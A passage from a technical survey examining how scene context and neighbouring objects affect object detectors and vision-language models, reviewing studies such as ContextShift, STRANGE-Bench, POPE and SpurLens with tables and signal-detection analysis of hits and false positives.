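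Whether to suppress the background depends on whether its link with the object will still hold where people use the system. AutoBackSwap is the safer choice if the link is an accident of how someone collected the training images, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. For fungi, the link is part of the biology, and Janouskova and colleagues used it without relying on background pixels. In their 2024 paper, they calculated how often each species occurs in each habitat and used these frequencies to adjust the predictions of a classifier given only the cropped fungus, which raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. As in the hydrant calculation, the habitat provides the prior and the crop provides the evidence. Someone who takes the system to another region can replace the habitat frequencies without retraining the classifier.

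## Object detectors and recognisers tested with changed surroundings

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, an object detector can miss an object or report one that isn't there when the surroundings change. Researchers have changed the surroundings by pasting objects into other photographs, covering parts of a photograph and generating whole scenes. Each method also changes something besides the context, so much of interpreting the results is separating the effect of context from the effects of those other changes.

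### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a photograph of a living room. Both photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined 80 kinds of object. The detector was a strong version of Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. It did not detect the elephant at all in several positions, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book that it had previously detected, and change a chair's label to "couch".

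The detector also mislabelled objects when the team picked pairs of photographs at random and pasted an object from one into the other. When they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs, the detector found the keyboard but relabelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects in 29 pictures. They matched the boxes from before and after the pasting and counted a position of the pasted object as affected if the average overlap, with unmatched boxes scoring zero, fell below 0.5. This happened in 20.6% of all positions, but in only 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered none of the others, so most of the disturbance came from covering other objects. Neither figure measures how often the detector missed the pasted object itself.

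Pasting has other side effects. The cut-out has abrupt edges that photographs rarely contain, and it may be the wrong size for the scene, such as an elephant no bigger than an armchair. Pasting can also change detections across the picture, because detectors propose many overlapping boxes and discard those that overlap one with a higher confidence score. When the cut-out covers an object, the detector may keep a box it would otherwise have discarded, and then discard another box that overlaps it.

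The team saw similar errors when they copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, so the errors don't require an unfamiliar combination of objects. In one case, a cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote".

A smaller experiment suggests a reason. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Random noise contains no information about where cats are usually found, so pixels around an object can change its label without giving any clue to what it is. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suspect that it causes most of the errors they saw.

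When a detector makes an error after an object's surroundings change, it may therefore have relied on the usual setting, or it may be sensitive to any change nearby. Pasting the same object into both fitting and unfitting scenes would distinguish these explanations, as the comparison of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand did for classifiers, but the elephant experiment has no such control.

### How much of the surroundings a detector takes in

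Detectors differ in how much of the photograph can influence a label. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) compared three designs in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*. R-CNN cuts each region out of the photograph before processing it. Faster R-CNN processes the whole photograph and then cuts each region out of the resulting grid of features. YOLO processes the whole photograph without cutting out any regions.

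They built small networks of each design and tested them on pictures made of four clothing photographs. The network had to decide whether the top-left photograph showed a pullover or a shirt, and the other three served as context. In the "matching" condition, pullovers always appeared with a coat, a dress and a bag, and shirts with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

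| Context | Region cut from the picture | Region cut from the features | Nothing cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random items | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Matching | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Matching in training, swapped in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Pullovers and shirts look alike, and the context always indicated which was which, so the networks with access to it learned to use little else. Real surroundings are never that reliable, so the last row doesn't estimate how often detectors fail on photographs. But it shows that cutting a region out of the features doesn't isolate the object, because each feature summarises a wide area of the picture.

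Kayhan and van Gemert ran both kinds of test on COCO photographs, blacking out either the background or the box containing the object. YOLOv3 did 4.7% better with only the background than with only the object. Faster R-CNN depended less on the background, but also named hidden objects far more often than chance. Both detectors did best with about 100 pixels of surroundings on each side of the object, and slightly worse with the whole photograph.

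Results differed greatly between objects. Without the background, YOLOv3 lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books. On dogs and fire hydrants, by contrast, both detectors lost more than 70% when the object itself was hidden.

A box labelled "traffic light" on a black rectangle is a real false positive. But as with classifiers, the rectangle itself is a clue to what it hides, and it can even look like the hidden object. YOLOv3 identified televisions 3.5% better when they were covered, presumably because a black rectangle in a living room looks like a television that is switched off.

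### The same object on 30 backgrounds

ContextShift includes the control that the elephant experiment lacked. Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 COCO photographs with a single labelled object and pasted each object onto 30 photographs of scenes. The scenes ranged from poor to good matches for the object, as measured by NPMI. They tested five detectors and counted boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25. The table shows the changes relative to the original photographs.

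| Detector | Misses | False positives | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

These percentages depend on how many objects a detector missed to begin with. Since each photograph has one labelled object, the three columns make it possible to work this out approximately. Let m be the original miss rate and f the original number of false positives per photograph. The boxes a detector loses are its lost hits plus its lost false positives, which for D-FINE gives:

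1.515m + 0.332f = 0.312(1 − m + f)

The solution is m = 0.171 − 0.011f, so if D-FINE made up to one false positive per photograph, it missed 16 or 17% of the objects on the original backgrounds and a little over 40% on the new ones. By the same calculation, Faster R-CNN missed at most 13% before and 44% after. Its 227% increase therefore reflects a low original miss rate, and on the new backgrounds it may have missed no more objects than D-FINE.

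The figures also average over the whole NPMI scale, including backgrounds that suit the object, so they don't measure the effect of an unsuitable setting. A control experiment indicates how much swapping backgrounds contributes by itself. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the backgrounds again using only the spelling of the object and scene names, which is unrelated to whether the object belongs in the scene. Misses still rose by 40 to 126%. When they sorted by how often object and scene occur together, without NPMI's correction for how common each is, misses rose by about 20% for two detectors and fell by 2 to 15% for the other three. The average evidently depends heavily on how one samples the backgrounds.

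Plain backgrounds had a smaller effect. On average, misses rose by 13% on a solid colour, 20% on a smooth gradient and 32% on blurry noise. The noise contains no scene, so the increase looks more like the interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues described than the effect of a misleading scene.

### Missing boxes and the peak in the middle

A detector might miss an object because its confidence drops below the cut-off, or because it never proposes a suitable box. Lowering the cut-off helps only in the first case. Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for what they call candidates, which are boxes with a confidence of at least 0.01 that sufficiently overlap the object's true box. The area shared by the two boxes had to be at least half of the total area they covered together. The photographs could contain any number of objects, but this analysis followed only one in each.

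| Match between object and background (NPMI) | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in confidence where a candidate remained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Candidates disappeared, but the confidence of those that remained hardly changed. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 recovered only some of the lost objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable background stops the detector from forming a candidate. The stable confidence is weaker support for this than it looks, because the average leaves out every object whose candidate vanished, and a box whose confidence fell from 0.3 to 0.005 counts as vanished. The results from lowering the cut-off are stronger evidence because they rule out a simple shift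 in criterion, like the one that separated System A's results in the street and the warehouse.

All five rows involve pasting, so the differences between them are the best measure of the setting's effect. On the worst-matched backgrounds, 22.5% of the candidates were lost, compared with 3.6% on those in the middle. Context therefore has a substantial effect, though a far smaller one than the headline increases in misses suggest.

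The best-matched backgrounds harmed detection more than moderately matched ones, which is harder to explain. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, sizes and positions for objects in familiar scenes, and that a pasted object falls outside it. A car pasted onto a street may be the wrong size for the lane or hang above the road. Biederman and colleagues found that people, too, have more trouble with an object in the wrong position than with one in the wrong kind of scene.

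If so, pasting causes the dip at the upper end, and unedited photographs shouldn't show it. Zlotnikov and colleagues checked this with 36,335 labelled objects in ordinary COCO photographs, using a classifier to identify the type of scene. They found a smaller dip. Compared with the middle fifth, misses were 29 to 66% higher for the worst-matched objects and 8 to 23% higher for the best-matched ones. But each fifth contains different objects. Books in a library, for example, match their setting but are also small, crowded and partly hidden. Pasting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the check can't show that the setting causes it.

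To deal with the edges, the team trimmed and softened the outline of each object, matched its brightness to the new background and blurred it slightly. They repeated the experiment with five levels of blending, from raw cut-outs to heavy smoothing. The level of blending changed the size of the effect but not the shape of the curve. None of the five levels corrects shadows, perspective or missing support, so the experiment rules out the edges as the explanation but not these other faults.

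Detection depends heavily on an object's size and orientation, even within its original photograph. Shrinking an object raised misses by an average of 106%, rotating it by 94% and moving it by 16%. In the comparable test, which also followed one object among several, new backgrounds raised misses by 24 to 72%.

### Why false positives fell

ContextShift shows that surroundings can make detectors overlook objects, but it cannot establish that surroundings don't also make them report objects that are absent. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only scenes with no detectable objects as backgrounds, so that they could attribute every box to the object they had pasted. If the detector used for filtering reported a hydrant on an empty street, that street would be excluded just as if it contained a hydrant. The filter therefore tends to remove the pictures in which a context-only test would find errors,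 especially if the detectors under test make the same mistakes as the one used for filtering.

The original photographs also contain clutter that detectors wrongly draw boxes around, and some real objects that the annotators missed. Both disappear with the background. On plain backgrounds, which contain nothing to detect, false positives fell by an average of 37 to 52%, about as much as on natural backgrounds. In the unedited photographs, where there was no filter, Faster R-CNN, RF-DETR and YOLO26M produced 1 to 8% more false positives outside the middle fifth than in it.

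Every test image contains the object, so these tests provide no data for the lower row of the hydrant table. Running the detectors on unfiltered backgrounds before pasting in any objects would fill that row with little extra work. Other evidence suggests that the detectors would report many objects that the images don't show, since YOLOv3 reported objects under black rectangles and Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro often reported absent objects in the test by Li and colleagues.

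Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 altered images added to COCO's 118,000. On ordinary photographs, misses fell from 0.123 per image to between 0.096 and 0.112, depending on the alteration. The number of boxes rose by 22 to 36%, far more than the extra hits can account for. On these figures, most of the new boxes were wrong or duplicates, so the retrained detectors were reporting objects more readily. Noise backgrounds and shrunken objects reduced misses more than swapped backgrounds did, which suggests that much of the benefit came from variety in general.

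### Photographs of objects in unlikely company

ContextShift changes the scene behind an object, whereas Gairola and colleagues examined the other objects in the picture. For each of COCO's 80 categories, they used NPMI to find the 20% of other categories that most typically appear with it and the 20% that least typically do. They then compared photographs of the target among typical neighbours with photographs of it among atypical ones.

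Every model did better with typical neighbours. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for the larger version of Co-DINO, a detector trained on COCO, to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. It was 6.3 points for Grounding DINO and 9.5 for both CLIP and the smaller Co-DINO. DINOv3, a network trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images and used here with a simple classifier on top, had a gap of 8.6 points. The scores are average precision for some models and F1 for others. F1 combines the share of reported objects that are really there with the share of present objects that the model reports. Because the measures differ, a larger gap in one family of models than in another doesn't mean a stronger dependence on context.

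These photographs are unedited, which avoids the problems of pasting, but there are few of them: 465 with typical neighbours and 389 with atypical ones. Of the 64 categories that remain, 28 have fewer than three atypical photographs. The gap is correspondingly unstable. If unlikely company causes it, comparing more extreme neighbours should widen it. For a Co-DINO detector with standard training, the results were:

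| Share of neighbours counted as typical, and as atypical | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2 |
| 40% | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.9 |
| 20% (used for the main results) | 9.2 |
| 10% | 4.9 |

On a larger set of more than 8,000 photographs from Objects365, another annotated collection, this detector's gap was only 2.4 points, or 4.6 when the team recalculated NPMI from Objects365 itself. For a fully retrained DINOv3, however, the gap was larger on Objects365 (13.8 or 7.9 points) than on COCO (5.5). All these comparisons show a gap, but no single estimate of its size is very reliable.

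### Rendered scenes with up to five neighbours

Photographs of unusual combinations of objects, such as a toaster beside a giraffe, are hard to find, so Gairola and colleagues generated them. STRANGE-Bench contains 5,523 scenes, each with a target object and zero to five neighbouring objects. A language model usually arranged the objects and wrote a caption, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the scene, and the segmentation model SAM3 located the objects in it. The team then used other models to detect unrequested objects. About 53% of the rendered scenes passed the checks, and 44.6% remained after the team cut the typical and atypical sets to the same size.

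The table gives average scores for scenes with typical and atypical neighbouring objects, except in the first row, where there are no neighbours and only the background is typical or atypical. The team fine-tuned the DINOv3 model in this table by retraining the whole network on COCO.

| Neighbours | DINOv3 (F1): typical / atypical | Co-DINO (AP): typical / atypical | Grounding DINO (AP): typical / atypical |
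|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 / 92.0 | 90.8 / 87.9 | 94.9 / 95.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 / 79.2 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 94.4 |
| 2 | 89.2 / 64.2 | 87.3 / 79.0 | 93.3 / 89.7 |
| 3 | 88.3 / 54.0 | 86.9 / 78.4 | 92.4 / 88.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 / 48.0 | 85.5 / 77.3 | 90.9 / 87.2 |

DINOv3's score falls from 92.0 to 48.0 as the number of atypical neighbours grows. Crowding can't explain this, because four typical neighbours lower the score by less than three points. Atypical neighbours lower the two detectors' scores much less. The detectors label one region at a time, whereas DINOv3 gives one list of labels for the whole picture, so every object can influence the label of every other.

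The different metrics also contribute to the contrast. F1 counts a label only if its score reaches 0.5, while average precision depends on how a detector ranks its boxes. If a classifier lowers its scores in unlikely settings, as in the hydrant calculation, many objects that are present will score below 0.5 even though the classifier still ranks them above absent ones. Some of the fall to 48.0 may therefore come from a change of criterion, but F1 alone can't show how much.

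In the row without neighbours, an unusual background made no difference to DINOv3 or Grounding DINO and lowered Co-DINO's score by about three points, which is surprising given the ContextShift results. A generator draws an object and its background together, with consistent lighting and physical support, and the captions specified simple scenes with every object fully visible. Pasted objects lack both advantages. Some of the harm in ContextShift probably comes from objects fitting poorly into the picture, and some from objects that were already hard to see.

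LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, had smaller gaps, and they did not grow with the number of neighbours. The team scored it differently from DINOv3. The model listed the objects in each scene, a program matched the names to COCO's categories, and the team averaged F1 over categories instead of over all labels. The comparison with DINOv3 is therefore loose, but the lack of growth is informative because the team scored every scene the same way.

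#### Whether the objects are recognisable

An image generator trained on few pictures of a toaster beside a giraffe might draw the toaster badly, and a model would then be right to miss it. To check for this, Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 generated scenes with the target object alone and 100 with the target among objects that almost never appear with it in COCO's training photographs, and asked them to list everything they recognised. People named the target in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second. For the fine-tuned DINOv3, the figures were 98.0% and 67.0%.

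This is the check needed for the hydrant calculation. The objects were plainly visible, so the misses are good evidence that the model relied too heavily on neighbouring objects. The scenes had one or two neighbours and came from an earlier version of the benchmark with looser checks, so the result doesn't directly cover scenes with four neighbours. DINOv3 also received images reduced to 224 pixels wide, less than a quarter of their original width, but its scores with typical neighbours show that small objects were not the main problem.

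The automatic checks may make some models look better than they are. They kept a scene only if SAM3 found every intended object, which removed scenes that a modern segmentation model fails on. They also removed every scene in which Grounding DINO reported an extra object, even if that object was not there. Grounding DINO's small gaps in the table therefore come from scenes that it helped to select.

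### Whether larger models do better

Gairola and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. Their more detailed results cover two kinds of scale separately, and the results for only one kind support that conclusion. The figures below are average gaps on the rendered scenes with zero to four neighbours.

| What increased | Models compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CLIP to OpenCLIP (400 million to 2 billion images) | 10.8 to 14.7 |
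| Training data | DINOv1 to DINOv2 to DINOv3 | 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9 |
| Size of network | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | 16.5 to 11.0 |
| Size of network | DINOv3, ViT-S to ViT-H+ | 28.1 to 19.8 |

Larger networks had smaller gaps. DINOv3's score on targets with never-paired neighbours rose from 19.0 to 52.8 across its range of sizes. OpenCLIP's gap fell only from 11.4 to 11.0 between the last two sizes, so its progress may have stalled. The larger OpenCLIP networks also divide the image into finer patches, which could help with small objects whatever is around them.

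The evidence on training data is weaker. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from different collections, and the three generations of DINO differ in their training methods as well as in the number of images. A gap can also widen when a model improves on both kinds of scene but improves more on typical ones. The comparison shows that adding more images of the usual kind doesn't reliably narrow the gap. It provides little evidence about much larger systems, and the largest model in the survey, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, was among those with small gaps.

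### Training with unlikely neighbours

If models learn from their training images which objects go together, changing the combinations in those images should weaken the habit. Gairola and colleagues call their method Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, or AAS. It takes the largest object a in a training photograph and pastes in other objects j with probability

P(j | a) ∝ exp(3.5 × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

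A is 1 for pairs that never occur together and 0.4 for a pair with an NPMI of +0.2, so a never-seen partner is e^(3.5 × 0.6), or about eight, times as likely to be pasted as the latter. Training starts with one of two older pasting methods and switches to AAS for the last part. Of the older methods, SCP copies real objects from another training photograph, and XPaste uses a mixture of real and generated cut-outs. The last part also adds 7,805 rendered scenes with atypical neighbours. The final network's weights are an average of the weights from this training and those of the network trained without AAS.

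| Model | Training | Gap on photographs | Gap on rendered scenes | Score with never-paired neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| DINOv3 | SCP | 3.7 | 4.3 | 86.5 |
| DINOv3 | XPaste | 4.1 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
| DINOv3 | XPaste + AAS | 3.9 | −0.8 | 96.1 |
| Co-DINO | Standard | 9.2 | 6.3 | 83.3 |
| Co-DINO | XPaste | 9.0 | 1.7 | 90.4 |
| Co-DINO | XPaste + AAS | 8.8 | 1.0 | 92.1 |
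| Grounding DINO | None on COCO | 6.3 | 2.4 | 92.4 |
| Grounding DINO | XPaste | 5.6 | 0.3 | 94.6 |
| Grounding DINO | XPaste + AAS | 6.0 | 0.3 | 95.2 |

Most of the improvement for DINOv3 came from ordinary pasting. Gairola and colleagues argue that the older methods preserve the usual combinations of objects, but a cut-out picked without regard to its neighbours will often land beside something unlikely. Preferring unlikely partners added about one point to XPaste on the atypical scenes and raised SCP's average on them from 87.1 to 91.2.

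Removing neighbouring objects from the training images didn't work. In a separate experiment, the team took photographs with two kinds of object, erased one kind, filled the hole and trained DINOv3 on the result. The gap shrank only from 20.0 to 18.2 points on rendered scenes and grew from 4.8 to 5.2 on photographs. DINOv3 apparently has to be trained on images of an object among varied neighbours, rather than alone.

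The gap on rendered scenes almost disappeared, whereas most of the gap on photographs remained. XPaste and AAS both use generated images, so the models' familiarity with such images may have contributed, but several results count against it as the main explanation. SCP uses no generated images and still cut DINOv3's rendered gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points. The gains from AAS also held for categories that never appeared in its rendered training scenes and for scenes from a second generator, though that generator was a smaller version of the first. The most likely cause of the rendered gap is therefore that the scenes combined objects that rarely appear together, because training that changed which objects appeared together nearly closed it.

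By the same reasoning, neighbouring objects probably explain only a small part of the gap between photographs with typical and atypical neighbours. The same training reduced DINOv3's 5.5-point gap by 1.6 points and Co-DINO's 9.2-point gap by 0.4. The two sets of photographs can also differ in the size of the target, how much of it is hidden and how cluttered the scene is, and pasting in random objects doesn't remove those differences. However, training with pasted objects may be too crude to carry over fully to real photographs. With only 389 atypical photographs, changes of a point or two are also close to the smallest the test can detect.

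## Vision-language models asked about unexpected and absent objects

Researchers can ask a vision-language model directly about any object, whether or not it is in the photograph, so both tests are easy to run without editing images. Choosing the questions is harder, because the error rates depend heavily on which objects and photographs the researchers pick.

### Yes/no polling

POPE, the benchmark behind the question "Is there a … in the image?", dates from 2023. An earlier method counted the absent objects that models mentioned in their descriptions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* criticised it because the results depended on the wording of the instructions and favoured short captions. POPE instead takes 500 images and asks six questions about each, three about present objects and three about absent ones. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic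 Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes three ways of choosing the absent objects:

- **Random:** any object that is not in the image.
- **Popular:** objects that are common in the collection as a whole.
- **Adversarial:** objects that often appear together with those in the image.

The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions in every setting (*Nullu*, 2024), so a model that always gives the same answer gets only half of them right.

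The adversarial questions test the effect of context alone, with the random questions as a comparison. But objects that often accompany others also tend to be common, like chairs and cups, and a model may report common objects more readily whatever the scene. The popular questions help separate this effect from that of context. Only a further rise in false positives from popular to adversarial questions suggests that the particular objects in the picture influence the model's answers. POPE has no equivalent test for objects that are present, most of which are in their usual places.

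POPE also no longer separates good models. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 88.6%, InternVL3-9B 88.7% and SmolVLM2, with only 2.2 billion parameters, 86.9%. Since such different models score so similarly, something other than their ability probably limits the scores, such as questions whose official answer is wrong or debatable.

### Photographs with and without the strongest cue

Hosseini and colleagues designed SpurLens to find the surroundings that affect each model most. It has four steps:

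1. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with the target object, such as a feeder for a bird. Further questions to GPT-4 weed out anything that is part of the target, looks like it or is hard to detect.
2. The detector OWLv2 searches every photograph for each of these cues and scores the photograph by its most confident box.
3. The model under test answers three versions of the yes/no question about the 50 or 100 highest-scoring photographs and the same number of lowest-scoring ones.
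4. The researchers compare the two groups for every cue and keep the cue with the largest difference.

They did this with photographs that contain the target, to measure hits, and with photographs that don't, to measure false positives. For COCO, the photographs without the target came from the same broad group, such as kitchen or food.

Qwen3.5's results for ImageNet and COCO seem to have changed places in the paper's summary tables. Its object-by-object gaps for COCO average about 14 points for hits and 16 for false positives, which match the gaps printed under ImageNet. The figures below undo the swap. Each cell gives the percentage of "yes" answers with and without the strongest cue, first for photographs that contain the object:

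| Hits | Hard ImageNet | ImageNet, 100 classes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3 / 93.4 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.0 / 88.2 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 97.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1 / 78.1 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 96.0 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 |

And for photographs that don't:

| False positives | ImageNet, 100 classes | COCO |
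|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

#### How much comes from picking the largest gap

Choosing the largest of many differences produces a gap even if no cue matters. Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect for hits by sorting the photographs at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On COCO, the average random gap was 8.4 to 10.6 points for four of the models, compared with 14.8 to 20.4 for the chosen cues. For Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, the random gap was 5.3 points and the reported gap was 5.9, so the cues added almost nothing there. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

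Some of their other results involve no such choice. When the team used a ranking of the Hard ImageNet photographs that earlier researchers had made with human help, the gaps in hits were 5.8 to 12.1 points. For false positives, the team used an existing set of photographs that show a known cue without the object. Four models reported the object in 3.2 to 12.5% of these and in 0.3 to 2.2% of random photographs. So the effect on false positives is real, but smaller than in the tables.

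#### What else differs between the photographs

A photograph without a contextual cue may still show the object in its usual place. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a fire hydrant, which Llama-3.2 recognised in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of unusual settings such as a warehouse. Their detailed results list a storm drain as the strongest cue for this model and object, with a gap of 12.7 points between photographs with and without one, but most hydrants without a visible storm drain are presumably still on a pavement.

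The photographs may also differ in how visible the object is. GPT-4o-mini reported cars 42 percentage points less often when the detector found no road, but a labelled car in a photograph without a road may well be a small shape in the distance or behind a window. When the team replaced the detector's cue labels with human ones, the gaps for 20 pairs of object and cue hardly changed. But the team didn't check whether people could see the object equally well in photographs with and without the cue.

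Missing labels are the main problem with measuring false positives. COCO's annotators didn't mark every object, and Hosseini and colleagues left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because so many had no label. Missing labels may also inflate some of the largest remaining gaps. Qwen3.5 reported "absent" books 68.7 points more often in photographs with a rug, but a room with a rug may well have a bookshelf that nobody labelled. Llama-3.2 reported absent sandwiches 67.7 points more often when there was mustard, probably because many of those photographs show hot dogs, which some people would call sandwiches. Unlabelled objects, like labelled ones, usually appear where people expect them, so they add more false positives to the photographs with the cue and make the context effect look larger. For bears and elephants, which annotators rarely miss, no cue raised any model's false positives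 by more than 1.3 points.

### A change in readiness to say "yes"

The cue raises both hits and false positives, which is what happens when an observer's criterion moves. Converting the COCO rates into sensitivity and criterion shows how much of the change this explains:

| Model | d′, with cue to without | c, with cue to without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2.78 to 2.94 | −0.29 to +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.77 to 3.04 | −0.50 to +0.55 |
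| Llama-3.2 | 2.56 to 2.62 | −0.37 to +0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.49 to 2.75 | −0.46 to +0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.39 to 2.65 | +0.02 to +0.87 |

All five models tell present from absent objects slightly better without the cue, but are much less ready to say "yes". LLaVA, for example, has a hit rate of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 21.8% with the cue, which give a d′ of about 2.5. Without the cue, the rates are 79.6% and 2.7%, d′ is about 2.8, and the criterion shifts by a full unit toward "no". System A showed the same pattern with hydrants.

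This shift isn't necessarily excessive. By the formula for the ideal observer's criterion, LLaVA's two criteria would be ideal if the odds were about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the object when the cue is present and 4.5 to 1 against it when the cue is absent. The model therefore answers as if the cue multiplied the odds by about 14. In the hydrant example, moving from the warehouse to the street multiplied the odds by more than 100. To judge whether 14 is too much, we would need to know how often each object actually appears with and without its cue.

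The calculation has several weaknesses. It uses rates averaged over more than 70 objects, and d′ calculated from averages is usually lower than the average d′. The hits and false positives come from different photographs and often from different cues. For LLaVA and birds, the cue is a branch for hits and a feeder for false positives. The researchers also chose one cue because it raised hits and the other because it raised false positives, so even random variation would look like a change of criterion.

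A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the selection and the mismatched cues. Hosseini and colleagues gave three models the pasted Waterbirds pictures and asked whether each showed a waterbird, after listing the species that count as one. The percentages of "yes" answers give these results:

| Model | On water: waterbirds / landbirds | On land: waterbirds / landbirds | d′, water to land | c, water to land |
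|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6 / 36.0 | 81.4 / 4.0 | 1.96 to 2.65 | −0.62 to +0.43 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 59.3 / 22.6 | 13.2 / 0.2 | 0.99 to 1.71 | +0.26 to +1.97 |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.3 / 61.0 | 79.9 / 29.1 | 1.30 to 1.39 | −0.93 to −0.14 |

The pattern is the same, with a much stricter criterion on land and no worse discrimination. The word "waterbird" suggests water, so the question may exaggerate the shift. But these figures cover all four cells using one kind of picture and one cue, and they support the main conclusion from COCO. The same distinction between discrimination and criterion was central to psychologists' dispute over whether a fitting scene improves people's perception or only their guesses.

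### Removing the object from the model's input

Hosseini and colleagues also tested what models report when the target is missing from an otherwise unchanged photograph. Many vision-language models cut an image into small squares and turn each one into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The team deleted the tokens for every square that the object touched. They also showed the models black images. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

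| Model | Hard ImageNet: with cue / without | COCO: with cue / without | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2 / 37.2 | 35.3 / 15.1 | 5.5 to 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5 / 20.4 | 34.8 / 15.1 | 4.0 to 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7 / 34.6 | 40.0 / 16.4 | 0 |

These rates are far higher than those for photographs that never contained the object. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that images with missing tokens are too unlike the training images. Another likely reason is that these photographs originally contained the object. A picture of a skier with the skis removed still shows snow, boots, poles and a skier's stance, even if it lacks the one cue the researchers used to sort it. Photographs in the group "without the cue" therefore contain much more relevant context than ordinary photographs without skis.

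Deleting an object's tokens is less conspicuous than blacking it out. The researchers asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with a picture of a monkey in a tree. Its output mentioned a floating silhouette with the object blacked out, but identified nothing wrong with the tokens deleted. But the remaining tokens keep their original positions, so their arrangement contains some information about the size and shape of the gap. Filling the gap with plausible background would avoid this but could add new clues.

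The black images contain no evidence, so a "yes" to one comes from the question or from a general tendency to agree. LLaVA never answered "yes" to a black image, but it often reported objects whose tokens were missing. A general tendency to agree therefore can't explain its errors, and the surroundings must have contributed.

### Prompts that warn about misleading surroundings

If a model relies too much on context, telling it to be careful might help. Hosseini and colleagues tried five remedies on three models. The results for LLaVA, in percentages of "yes" answers with and without the cue, are typical:

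| Prompt | Hits | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 91.4 / 85.2 | 12.5 / 2.1 |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 92.4 / 86.4 | 11.0 / 1.9 |
| Describe everything and beware of misleading backgrounds | 99.2 / 91.2 | 24.6 / 5.8 |
| Describe the main objects first, then answer | 89.3 / 72.0 | 5.6 / 0.8 |
| Warning with a list of possible cues | 94.8 / 81.2 | 11.1 / 1.6 |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 89.6 / 82.7 | 9.5 / 1.4 |

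The general warning nearly doubled the false positives in photographs with the cue. Asking for a description first more than halved them, but LLaVA then missed many more objects when the cue was absent. Both prompts mainly changed how readily the model answered "yes". The list of cues had a similar effect on Llama-3.2, reducing its false positives from 11.0% to 4.8% but also its hits from 95.1% to 73.3%. Even when the prompt named the strongest cue, most of the difference between photographs with and without it remained. The majority vote was the only method that increased hits and reduced false positives for all three models, though only slightly.

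### Image encoder or language model

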